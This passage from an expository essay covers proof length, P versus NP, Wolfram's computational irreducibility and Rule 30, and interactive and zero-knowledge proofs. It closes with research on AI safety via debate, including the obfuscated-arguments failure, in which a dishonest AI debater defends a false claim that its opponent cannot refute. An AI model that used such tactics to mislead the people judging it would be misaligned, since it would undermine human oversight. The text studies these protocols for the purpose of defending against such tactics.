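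People see at once that the conclusion follows, since 1 has D and whenever a number has D, so does the next. In first-order logic, however, we can speak only about individual objects, and the premises contain no general principle of induction. Roughly speaking, a derivation has to show that 2 has D, then 3, then 4, and so on up to f(5, 5). Boolos proved that in a standard textbook system every derivation has at least f(4, 4) symbols. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) quotes his description of writing one out as "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility".

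Second-order logic also lets us speak about sets of objects, and this makes a short proof possible. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Let N be the collection of objects that belong to every inductive set. The main step is to prove that f never leads out of N:

1. Starting from any x in N, f(1, x) stays in N, because each increase in x only adds 2.
2. If f(n, x) stays in N for every x in N, then so does f(n + 1, x), because the third premise builds each value of f(n + 1, x) by applying f(n, ·) to the one before.
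3. It follows that f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are.

Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is too. The last two premises imply that the objects with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N, including f(5, 5), has D. Ketland (2005) reports in *Some more curious inferences* that the full second-order proof, without abbreviations, fills less than a page.

Boolos concluded that first-order derivations can't be a good model of how people recognise that one thing follows from another. His example also shows that a lower bound on proof length applies only to a particular proof system, since a person who can define N doesn't need the long first-order derivation.

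The hard part of finding a short proof can be finding the right definitions. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave the inference to several automated provers for higher-order logic, which allows reasoning about sets and properties. The provers could not prove it unaided, but they found the lemmas and the short proof once they were given two definitions. One defined an inductive set, and the other defined what it means for f(x, y) to belong to every such set. When the two definitions were combined into one statement, the prover E took a few milliseconds.

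### Pigeons and holes

New definitions can help even in much simpler logic. According to the pigeonhole principle, n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes with at most one in each. In Ketland's everyday version, 100 people live in 99 houses, so at least two must share a house. He estimates that a first-order derivation mentioning no numbers or sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols, although non-mathematicians find such inferences obvious.

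We can state the principle in propositional logic using one true-or-false variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. Each pigeon gets a clause listing all the holes it could be in, and further clauses forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole. Together these clauses are contradictory, and the task is to derive the contradiction. Resolution, a simple proof system that underlies many automated solvers, has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x".

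Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle has a length at least exponential in n, the number of holes, so doubling n roughly squares his lower bound. Nordström and de Rezende (2023) write in *Lecture 20* that resolution "has no clue how to count". In 2005 the prover on Ketland's desktop computer took 21 minutes for the case n = 7.

Stephen Cook had already found a way around this in 1976. He allowed a proof to introduce new variables as abbreviations for combinations of old ones, and used them to remove one pigeon and one hole at a time. When the last pigeon and the last hole are removed, any other pigeon in that hole moves to the hole the last pigeon left, and the rest stay where they are. So if n + 1 pigeons could fit into n holes, then n pigeons could fit into n − 1 holes, and so on down to two pigeons in one hole, which is impossible. *Towards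 the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022) explains that each stage takes on the order of n^3 clauses and the whole proof n^4, so doubling the number of holes makes Cook's proof only about 16 times longer. The paper also reduces the total to the order of n^3.

Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, gave polynomial-length proofs in Frege systems, the ordinary textbook systems of propositional logic, without using definitions to introduce new variables. The proofs express counting in logical formulas, so they resemble what a person does when comparing 100 people with 99 houses.

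Researchers are still extending Haken's result to stronger systems. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (Braun 2026) proves such a bound for a system that can also reason about whether sums of variables are odd or even. Braun had substantial help from Claude and GPT models. But each of these bounds covers only one proof system. Nobody has shown that every propositional proof system has formulas whose proofs are all very long, and a proof of that would also settle the P versus NP question.

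### Finding a short proof that exists

Even a short proof may be very hard to find. In 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a machine that takes a formula F and a number n and decides whether F has a proof of n symbols. A machine can do this by trying every text of that length. Gödel asked how the number of steps the best possible machine needs grows with n.

Gödel wrote that if the number of steps needed to find a proof of length n grew only in proportion to n or n^2, a machine could replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. We could pick n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. A hundred pages of formal proof might contain 300,000 symbols. With an alphabet of 100 characters, trying every text of that length means checking 10^600,000 texts. A method that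 took n^2 steps would need only 90 billion, which a laptop could run in minutes if each step took only a few operations.

Gödel's question is a form of P versus NP, which is about problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Finding a proof of a given length is among the hardest of these problems, in that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Such a method would also remove most of the guesswork from distillation, because we could find out for certain whether any theorem has a formal proof of a hundred pages, and obtain the proof if it does.

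Gödel thought it quite possible that such a method exists. Most computer scientists now believe the opposite, that P does not equal NP, but the question was still open in November 2026, according to the Chinese news article *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (凤凰网, 2026). Theorists have shown that three broad families of methods cannot settle it, at least without overturning widely held assumptions about cryptography. The article reports that in June 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow saw no workable approach. He advised people to start with the much easier task of proving that one standard problem has no quadratic-time solution, and predicted they would fail at that too.

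According to the same article, the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman saw a recent proof by an OpenAI model as evidence that P ≠ NP. The proof settled a question about Landau–Siegel zeros that number theorists had been unable to answer for decades, and Ben Green at Oxford soon had a version only five pages long. This shows that people can overlook a short proof for decades, but it is weak evidence about P versus NP, which is the question of whether any fast method exists, including methods nobody has thought of. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave open how hard it is to find the proof of any particular theorem, because it would rule out only a method that is fast in every case.

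Lower bounds on proof length don't settle particular cases either. Logicians have proved them for sentences constructed for the purpose, such as G, and for families of formulas in deliberately restricted systems. For a theorem from ordinary mathematics, we usually have only an upper bound, the length of the shortest known proof. Sernau's Lean proof sets such a bound for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has a useful estimate of how many lines are necessary, in Lean or in a richer system with definitions not yet invented.

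## Computational irreducibility and its exceptions

A process, like a theorem, may have a shortcut that nobody has found, but Wolfram believes many processes have none. His main examples are elementary cellular automata, which are simple enough to run on squared paper.

### Two rules run by hand

An elementary cellular automaton has a single row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). A cell's new colour depends only on its own old colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers each rule by reading its eight new colours as a binary number.

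Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Rule 30 depends on the cell itself and its right neighbour. If either was black, the new cell takes the opposite colour to the left neighbour, and if both were white, it copies the left neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, the two rules give:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
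| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. We can imagine each black cell sending one token down to the left and one down to the right, with two tokens cancelling if they land on the same cell. A cell is then black if an odd number of paths lead to it from the starting cell. The number of paths with n steps, k of them to the right, is the binomial coefficient "n choose k", which is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k is in a position where n also has a 1.

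One million in binary is 11110100001001000000. It has seven 1s, so row one million has 2^7 = 128 black cells. The number 64 is 1000000 in binary, and its only 1 is in the same position as the last 1 in one million. The cell reached by 64 steps to the right and 999,936 to the left is therefore black. Running the automaton that far would take about a trillion cell updates, while the shortcut compares twenty binary digits.

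The shortcut works because patterns from separate starting cells add together under Rule 90, with overlaps cancelling. If p, q and r are the colours (0 or 1) of the left, middle and right cells, Rule 30 makes the new cell 1 when p + q + r + qr is odd and 0 when it is even. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, notes that without the product qr this would be Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. With the product, patterns can no longer be added together in this way, and nobody knows a shortcut for computing the middle column of Rule 30's pattern.

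The edges of the Rule 30 pattern are easier to predict. From step 2 onward, every row begins with black, black, white. The next row's fourth cell lies under that white cell, which has a black cell on its left, so it takes the opposite color to the fourth cell of the row above. The fourth cell therefore alternates, and row one million begins with black, black, white, white. Diagonals parallel to the right edge also repeat, with periods that are powers of 2, but the periods soon become very long. According to *Rule 30*, a page from the amateur project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows.

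### Wolfram's thesis

After experimenting with many automata, Wolfram conjectured in a 1985 paper in *Physical Review Letters* that most of those whose behaviour looks complex are irreducible. He also argued that irreducible processes are common in nature, which would explain why physicists have had so little success with complex systems.

Wolfram's 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* added the Principle of Computational Equivalence. It holds that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are "computations of equivalent sophistication", as quoted in *Cellular Automata*, an essay on his work. A brain or computer that predicts a system also performs a computation. If that computation is no more sophisticated than the system's, he argues, it can't systematically reach the result before the system does.

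*Can AI Solve Science?* applies Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility to AI. It concludes that AI will never solve all of science, because an AI has to do the same irreducible work as anyone else. Wolfram says science is possible because every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that we can work out with limited effort. The edges of Rule 30 are an example. He expects AI to help find more pockets.

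Wolfram also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million runs of one automaton to predict the second half of each run from the first. It was usually right where the behaviour was simple, but only vaguely right elsewhere. This is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, because the network was small and a different method might have found one.

If Wolfram is right that a particular result is computationally irreducible, a superhuman AI would have no hidden insight into it. The AI would have run the computation, and a person could understand the rule just as well. Irreducibility therefore can't explain why an AI would understand something that people can't.

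Equivalent sophistication does not by itself imply irreducibility, because two systems can be able to compute the same things at very different speeds. For example, a universal automaton can run a program that adds 3 a million times, but multiplying 3 by a million gives the answer sooner. Wolfram partly accepts this point. In his 2019 announcement, he writes that universality concerns which computations a system can perform from some starting pattern, not how long a particular result takes.

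Scott Aaronson's 2002 *Book Review* of *A New Kind of Science* covers the book's claims about computational complexity and fundamental physics. He thought the book's real contribution was a perspective on existing ideas, and that readers could have judged this more easily if Wolfram had been more cautious and more willing to acknowledge earlier work. Wolfram later said that lower bounds on computing time are always very hard to prove, and that he "strongly" suspects Rule 30 is irreducible. He has applied many statistical tests to its centre column and found no significant departure from randomness.

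### What theorists have proved

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had already proved a form of irreducibility in 1965. Their time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems need long computations. The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument about the halting problem. Let D be a program that runs any program p, of length n, on p's own text for up to 2^n steps. D then gives the opposite of p's yes-or-no answer, or answers yes if p hasn't answered. A program q that always gave D's answers in far fewer steps would be wrong about its own text, because D would have time to see q's answer and contradict it. (If q's text is too short for the argument, we can pad it with unused instructions.)

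So no general method can determine what a program will do within 2^n steps much faster than running the program. Particular programs may still have shortcuts, as with the halting problem.

The elementary automaton Rule 110 is known to share this difficulty. Under this rule, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both neighbours are black. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes how to encode any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in a starting pattern so that the automaton simulates the machine. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that the simulation takes only polynomially longer than the machine itself, not exponentially longer as researchers originally thought. If we could predict Rule 110 from every such starting pattern as quickly as we can predict Rule 90 with binomial coefficients,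 we could therefore predict every program quickly, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

Neary and Woods also proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. This means that if many processors working in parallel could do it very quickly, they could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Most theorists think some of these problems can't be sped up this way. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) states that finding a cell's colour requires simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts". P-completeness doesn't imply this, because even if those theorists are right, a cleverer method might still save an ordinary computer much of the work.

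Widely held beliefs about what is hard to compute can also be wrong. Many conditional lower bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the hypothesis is false.

Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye tried to define irreducibility precisely in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. They consider a function f whose values f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on might be the successive states of an automaton. A follow-up, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), restates their definition. The function is irreducible if nobody can compute f(n) without following approximately the same path as a machine that computes every value from f(1) to f(n) in turn. Rule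 90 is not irreducible under this definition, because the binomial method finds a cell in row one million without computing any earlier row.

They prove that if a system is irreducible in this sense, no computation of its nth state can be faster than the simulation. The proof derives a limit on a computation's speed from a condition on how it reaches its result, but someone still has to show that a given system meets the condition. Showing this for Rule 30 would settle one of Wolfram's prize questions.

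### The Rule 30 prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1:

- Does the column never become periodic?
- Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
- Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps?

Running the rule directly takes about n^2 cell updates, so the third question allows for a much faster method. Wolfram knew of no useful lower bound. The easily proved bounds establish little more than that a computer has to read the digits of n, which takes about log n steps.

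His team had computed a billion cells, and the column hadn't become periodic. There were 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. The difference is about 50,000, which wouldn't be surprising for a fair coin, since a billion tosses typically give a difference of around 30,000.

A long run can still mislead. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays the same for at least a million. A more extreme example comes from number theory, where a standard estimate of the number of primes up to n is too high in every case anyone has checked, but mathematicians have proved that it becomes too low somewhere below 10^317.

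The first question has seen the most progress. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. The argument for adjacent columns relies on the fact that, in Rule 30, two adjacent columns determine the column to their left. If both eventually repeated with some period, every column further left would repeat with that period from the same step onward. But a column far enough to the left stays white for more than a whole period after that step, so it would have to stay white forever. This is a contradiction, because the pattern's black left edge eventually reaches that column.

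Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, shows that the centre column can't become constant. For any right half of the starting row, only one left half keeps the centre constant. Unless the whole row is white, that left half contains infinitely many black cells, so no other row with finitely many black cells can produce a constant column. The same holds for a column that becomes constant later, because the pattern still has only finitely many black cells at that point. The argument doesn't extend to columns that alternate between black and white, and Condrey leaves open whether the column can repeat with any period longer than one.

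Another partial result limits how simple a shortcut could be. For some automata, a finite machine can compute a column from the binary digits of n. If the cell is black when n has an odd number of 1s, for example, the machine needs only two internal states. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a finite machine reading the digits from the right would need at least 8,191 states to produce Rule 30's centre column. A larger machine or a different kind of shortcut remains possible.

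At least two papers claim stronger results. Das's *Rule 30* (2022) offers a solution to the first question, and the self-published *Rule 30 Resolved* (2026) claims to settle the automaton's behaviour more generally. But Condrey's September 2026 paper still treats the first question as unresolved, and in October *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler* listed all three questions as open.

### Predicting less than everything

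The prize questions are about exact cells, but scientists often want to know something less detailed. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether elementary automata become predictable when some of the detail is left out. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection, which replaces each block by a single coarse cell and discards some information.
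3. Look for a rule that updates the coarse cells correctly.

The coarse rule has to be exact, meaning that for every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then running the coarse rule for one step.

Rule 146 shows how this can work. It turns a cell black if the cell and both neighbours were black, or if the cell was white and exactly one neighbour was black. Its patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and made a coarse cell black only if all three were black. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, which turns a cell black only if it and both neighbours were black.

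Under Rule 146, three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, and so from nine three steps earlier. Solid black regions therefore shrink by two cells per step, and we can predict exactly how long each one lasts without working out the irregular pattern around it.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their mirror images and versions with black and white swapped. These failures may only reflect limited computing power. There are 65,534 non-trivial ways to reduce blocks of four cells to black or white, but more than four billion for blocks of five. For larger blocks they used a different search, which merged two block patterns and then made any further mergers that this required.

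Successful coarse-grainings vary greatly in how informative they are. Rule 110 reduces to Rule 0, which turns every cell white, because Rule 110 can never produce the block 01010. If a coarse cell is black only for that block, all coarse cells are white after the first step. The prediction is correct, but we learn from it only that 01010 never appears after the initial state.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), has a better example, Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's universal automaton with 14 colours. Albert and Culik left part of the rule table unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having cells keep their colour wherever the table gave no rule. The automaton then reduces to a four-colour one in which no cell ever changes colour and which records three kinds of persistent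 structure.

Israeli and Goldenfeld call universal automata irreducible because no method can answer every question about their long-run behaviour. This differs from having no shortcut for computing the state after n steps. Rule 146, one of the automata they coarse-grain, has not been proved irreducible in either sense. Their results therefore show that a universal system can have predictable features, but not that anyone has found a useful coarse-graining of a system proved to have no shortcuts.

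Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue in the longer paper that coarse-graining gets easier at larger scales. The rule for blocks of N cells is a huge table, but a short program can generate it from the original rule, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low relative to its size. In experiments on thousands of random automata, simpler tables were more likely to have a valid projection. They conjecture that almost every automaton has a valid projection at a large enough scale, though many of these projections may be as uninformative as the reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0.

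### When a feature has an explanation

A feature of an unpredictable process can have a short explanation if the details we ignore don't affect it. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. The three possible numbers correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, and they change according to an exact rule. Someone asking why a jam lasts doesn't need to know where every car is. Philosophers discuss such features as "real patterns".

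Statistical features can have explanations too. If we start Rule 30 from a random row, each cell has exactly a 50% chance of being black at every later step. The cell's colour after t steps depends on the starting cells up to t places away on either side. Flipping the leftmost of these always changes the result, so exactly half of the possible starting rows make the cell black. As *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) notes, this gives no information about the pattern that grows from a single black cell, because that is just one starting row. This is why the second prize question, which concerns that pattern, is still open.

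By the same argument, coarse-graining fails when a summary of a random starting row omits that one distant cell, because predictions of the later cell based on that summary can't beat a coin toss. The same is true of Rule 90, even though someone who knows the whole starting row can compute the later cell quickly. A result can therefore depend on fine details without needing a long computation.

A question about a system can be hard to answer even if it leaves out nearly all the detail. For example, no method can determine for every starting pattern whether all activity in a universal automaton eventually dies out. This yes-or-no question is a version of the halting problem.

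A coarse description can also be correct but useless for a particular purpose. The four-colour version of Albert and Culik's automaton describes structures that never change, but it omits the output that someone running a program on the automaton would want.

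## Interactive proofs and conviction without understanding

Even when a computation has no shortcut, someone who cannot repeat it may be able to check its result. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim, and the verifier asks questions that the prover cannot predict. The verifier does not have to trust the prover, and has only a tiny chance of accepting a false claim. It can thus become almost certain that the claim is true without knowing why.

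### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six lines, with two at every point, but they are not isomorphic because the ring is in one piece and the triangles are in two. Large graphs may have no such obvious difference, and there are about 10^158 ways to relabel a graph of 100 points.

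A prover can show that graphs A and B are not isomorphic without naming any difference between them. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B, shuffles the labels of that graph at random, and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover says which graph it came from.
3. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of A is indistinguishable from a shuffled copy of B, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly in all k rounds is 1/2^k, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

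Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, published in 1991, were interested in this problem partly because nobody knew how to write a short conventional proof that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier in the protocol already knows the right answer to every question, so the answers themselves provide no new information. The only news is that the prover can give them. (A dishonest verifier could send some third graph and learn which of the two it matches. The full protocol therefore makes the verifier first show that the graph came from A or B.)

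### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised in 1989, checks the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of 0s and 1s. Thaler (2023) uses the example g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*. This polynomial has eight such inputs, and its values on them add up to 12.

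Suppose the prover and verifier calculate with the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, returning to 0 after 100. These numbers form a finite field, a finite system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The numbers in this example all stay below 101, so ordinary arithmetic gives the same results.

The prover first claims that the sum is 12. It then adds up g over the four choices of y and z, leaving x open, and sends the resulting polynomial, 8x³ + 2x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 should add up to 12. The verifier checks this, picks a random value for x, and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there. The same thing happens with y and then z:

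| Round | Prover's message | Verifier's check | Random choice | Value to justify next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8x³ + 2x + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | x = 2 | 69 |
| 2 | 34 + y | 34 + 35 = 69 | y = 3 | 37 |
| 3 | 16 + 5z | 16 + 21 = 37 | z = 6 | 46 |

Finally, the verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 directly. This matches, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claims that the sum is 13 has to send a false polynomial in the first round, such as 8x³ + 3x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 12. At x = 2 this gives 71 instead of 69, so the prover has to defend another false number. It could send 35 + y, which gives 38 at y = 3, and then 16 + 6z, which gives 52 at z = 6. But the verifier finds that g(2, 3, 6) is 46, and rejects the claim.

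The lie goes undetected only if a false polynomial agrees with the true one at the verifier's random choice. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. The verifier checks that the messages have degree at most 3 in x and 1 in y and z, so the lie can go undetected at no more than three of the 101 values in the first round and one in each of the others. The total chance is at most 5/101, or just under 5%. Thaler's general bound is the number of variables times the highest degree in any variable, divided by the size of the field, which gives 9/101 here. In practice the field usually has at least 2^128 elements, which puts the same bound below one in 10^37.

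Adding up the eight values directly would have been easier, but a polynomial in 100 variables has about 10^30 such inputs. The verifier would still need only 100 short messages and one evaluation of g. The prover has to compute the whole sum, but proving the answer takes only a constant factor more work than finding it. The verifier also learns a little besides the total. In the example, the first message shows that inputs with x = 0 contribute 1 and those with x = 1 contribute 11.

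### What interactive proofs cover

Many logical questions can be written as sums of this kind. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes ab and "not a" becomes 1 − a. The number of ways to make a formula true is then the sum of a polynomial over all inputs of 0s and 1s. *Lecture Notes 22* dates the sum-check result to 13 December 1989 and Adi Shamir's extension to 26 December.

*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proves that a verifier can check a claim interactively in polynomial time exactly when a computer could settle it using a polynomial amount of memory. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, sets no separate limit on running time, so it includes computations that take exponentially long.

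It also includes perfect play in many board games. "The first player can force a win" means that the first player has a move such that, for every reply, they have another move, and so on until they win. A computer can explore every line of play one at a time, reusing its memory, provided the number of moves in a game grows only polynomially with the size of the board. A prover who had solved such a game on a huge board could therefore convince a verifier that the first player can force a win without revealing a strategy, and the verifier would still not know how to win.

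Written proofs are hard to spot-check because one bad line can invalidate a whole proof. Reading 1,000 random lines of Alpöge's 17-million-line proof would miss a single bad line more than 99.99% of the time. The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, shows that anyone with a formal proof can efficiently rewrite it, with some redundancy, so that a few random spot checks expose an error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a version in which each check reads just three bits. The rewriting again relies on polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere, so an error cannot be confined to one place. If each check caught a false proof 40% of the time, 50 checks would read 150 bits, about 19 typed characters, and would miss a false proof less than once in a hundred billion times.

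### Conviction that conveys nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier of a claim and conveys nothing else. More precisely, the verifier could have generated a realistic record of the conversation without the prover's help.

Suppose a prover has coloured a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. In each round, the prover randomly swaps the three colours around and seals each region's colour in its own box. The verifier picks one border and opens the boxes for the regions on either side. The two colours differ, but the random swap prevents the verifier from learning anything about the original colouring. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must fail this check. On a map with 100 borders, a cheating prover has at most a 99% chance of passing each round, and at most about a two-in-a-billion chance of passing 2,000 rounds.

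Goldreich and colleagues proved that, if secure encryption exists, every claim with a short, quickly checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. "This theorem has a Lean proof of at most 17 million lines" is such a claim. In principle, then, Alpöge could have made mathematicians nearly certain that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis without revealing anything about the argument in his proof.

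Verifiers can check even harder claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate and comparing their answers. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen studied provers who share entangled quantum particles. Measurements of these particles can be correlated in ways that no plan agreed in advance could reproduce. Their theorem, MIP* = RE, implies that two such provers could convince a polynomial-time verifier that a program eventually stops, whenever it does. Even if the program runs for as long as the Busy Beaver function allows, the verifier's work grows only polynomially with the program's length. The result doesn't cover claims that a program never stops. It also assumes provers with unlimited computing power, so nobody could carry out the protocol in general.

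### What the prover pays

Practical systems replace the conversation with one short message, called a succinct argument. ZKProof (2020) explains that the sum-check protocol alone is neither succinct for such claims nor zero-knowledge, but becomes both when combined with cryptographic commitments, which bind the prover to its data in advance. An argument gives a weaker guarantee than a proof because convincing arguments for false claims exist, although finding one is computationally infeasible.

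Thaler recalls that a naive implementation of the early theory would have taken the prover trillions of years, even for very short computations. The computation required has since fallen far enough for blockchains to use succinct arguments routinely. Thaler writes in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* that the fastest known provers are based on sum-check and often do an amount of arithmetic proportional to the number of terms in the sum.

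Proving that a program ran correctly still takes much more computing than running it, because each step of an ordinary program turns into many operations on field elements. Around 2025, general-purpose systems commonly needed tens of thousands of times as much computing as the program itself. At 50,000 times, proving one minute of computation would occupy the same machine for about five weeks, though checking the result could take well under a second.

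### Debate between AI systems

All these protocols require an exact definition of the computation. If some steps depend on a person's judgement, there is no such definition, because nobody can write human judgement out as code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem fail for computations that can consult such a black box, which one can query but not inspect.

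Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, got around this by adding a second prover. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides who wins. Suppose one system, Alice, says how many primes there are below 2^20 (about a million) and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, picks it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

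Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. For real systems and human judges, they rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they say only experiments can test.

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a way debate can fail, called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, but Alice says that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor of x. Bob can run a quick test showing that x is not prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. But to show which one, he would have to find a factor, which may be infeasible. If he can't find one, he loses the debate even though he is right.

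Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by making Alice write out every step. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. An honest debater needs little more computing than the task itself and can beat even an opponent with unlimited computing power, while the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. The theorem assumes that people could have checked the complete argument given enough time, and that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements. If these judgements vary by chance, the result must also not be too sensitive to small shifts in them. The protocol can therefore reduce the time people spend checking a long argument, but it doesn't help when nobody could write the argument out.

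*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement to write everything out. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob gives each a probability. She then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob can spread his doubt over all the subclaims, and Alice cannot show that he is badly wrong about any of them.

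An honest Alice is sure of a good score only if she can answer every subquestion and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't need these assumptions, but it holds only on average over many questions. Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step. The July 2026 version corrects an earlier version of the main theorem, which was wrong because of how it defined stability.

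*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improved on this with a protocol that works for each individual question. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must not support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking from the 66 at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, Bob wins by pointing out that a single mistake could overturn her conclusion.

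If checking each paper required two more layers of the same kind, the bottom layer would contain 99^3 claims, or nearly a million. One debate would still catch a false answer with a probability of at least 1/64, and about 300 debates would catch it 99% of the time. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on such problems. They think it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE will help, because using them would essentially require reading the code of human judgement.

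Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove in *How to Avoid Debate* that one prover can replace two debaters if the final answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) show in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that checking cannot in general be made private (zero-knowledge) when correctness depends on outside judgements, even with two debaters. It can be if whoever makes the judgements signs them cryptographically.

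*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with all-powerful debaters, a judge can check a computation by a circuit of 2^30 logic gates, about a billion, by reading only 33 bits. Bob uses 30 of those bits to identify the gate he disputes. The other three are Alice's values for that gate's output and two inputs.

Most of these theorems treat the judge's answers as correct by definition, but real judges make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a fallible person who questions a single AI. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim more chances to fail. If a person wrongly failed 1% of valid steps and rejected the claim at the first failure, a true claim would survive 100 checks only 37% of the time. Errors may do more damage in training. *Towards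 a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases in which every misjudged debate can lead to many mistakes in what the AI learns.

### What the verifier is left with

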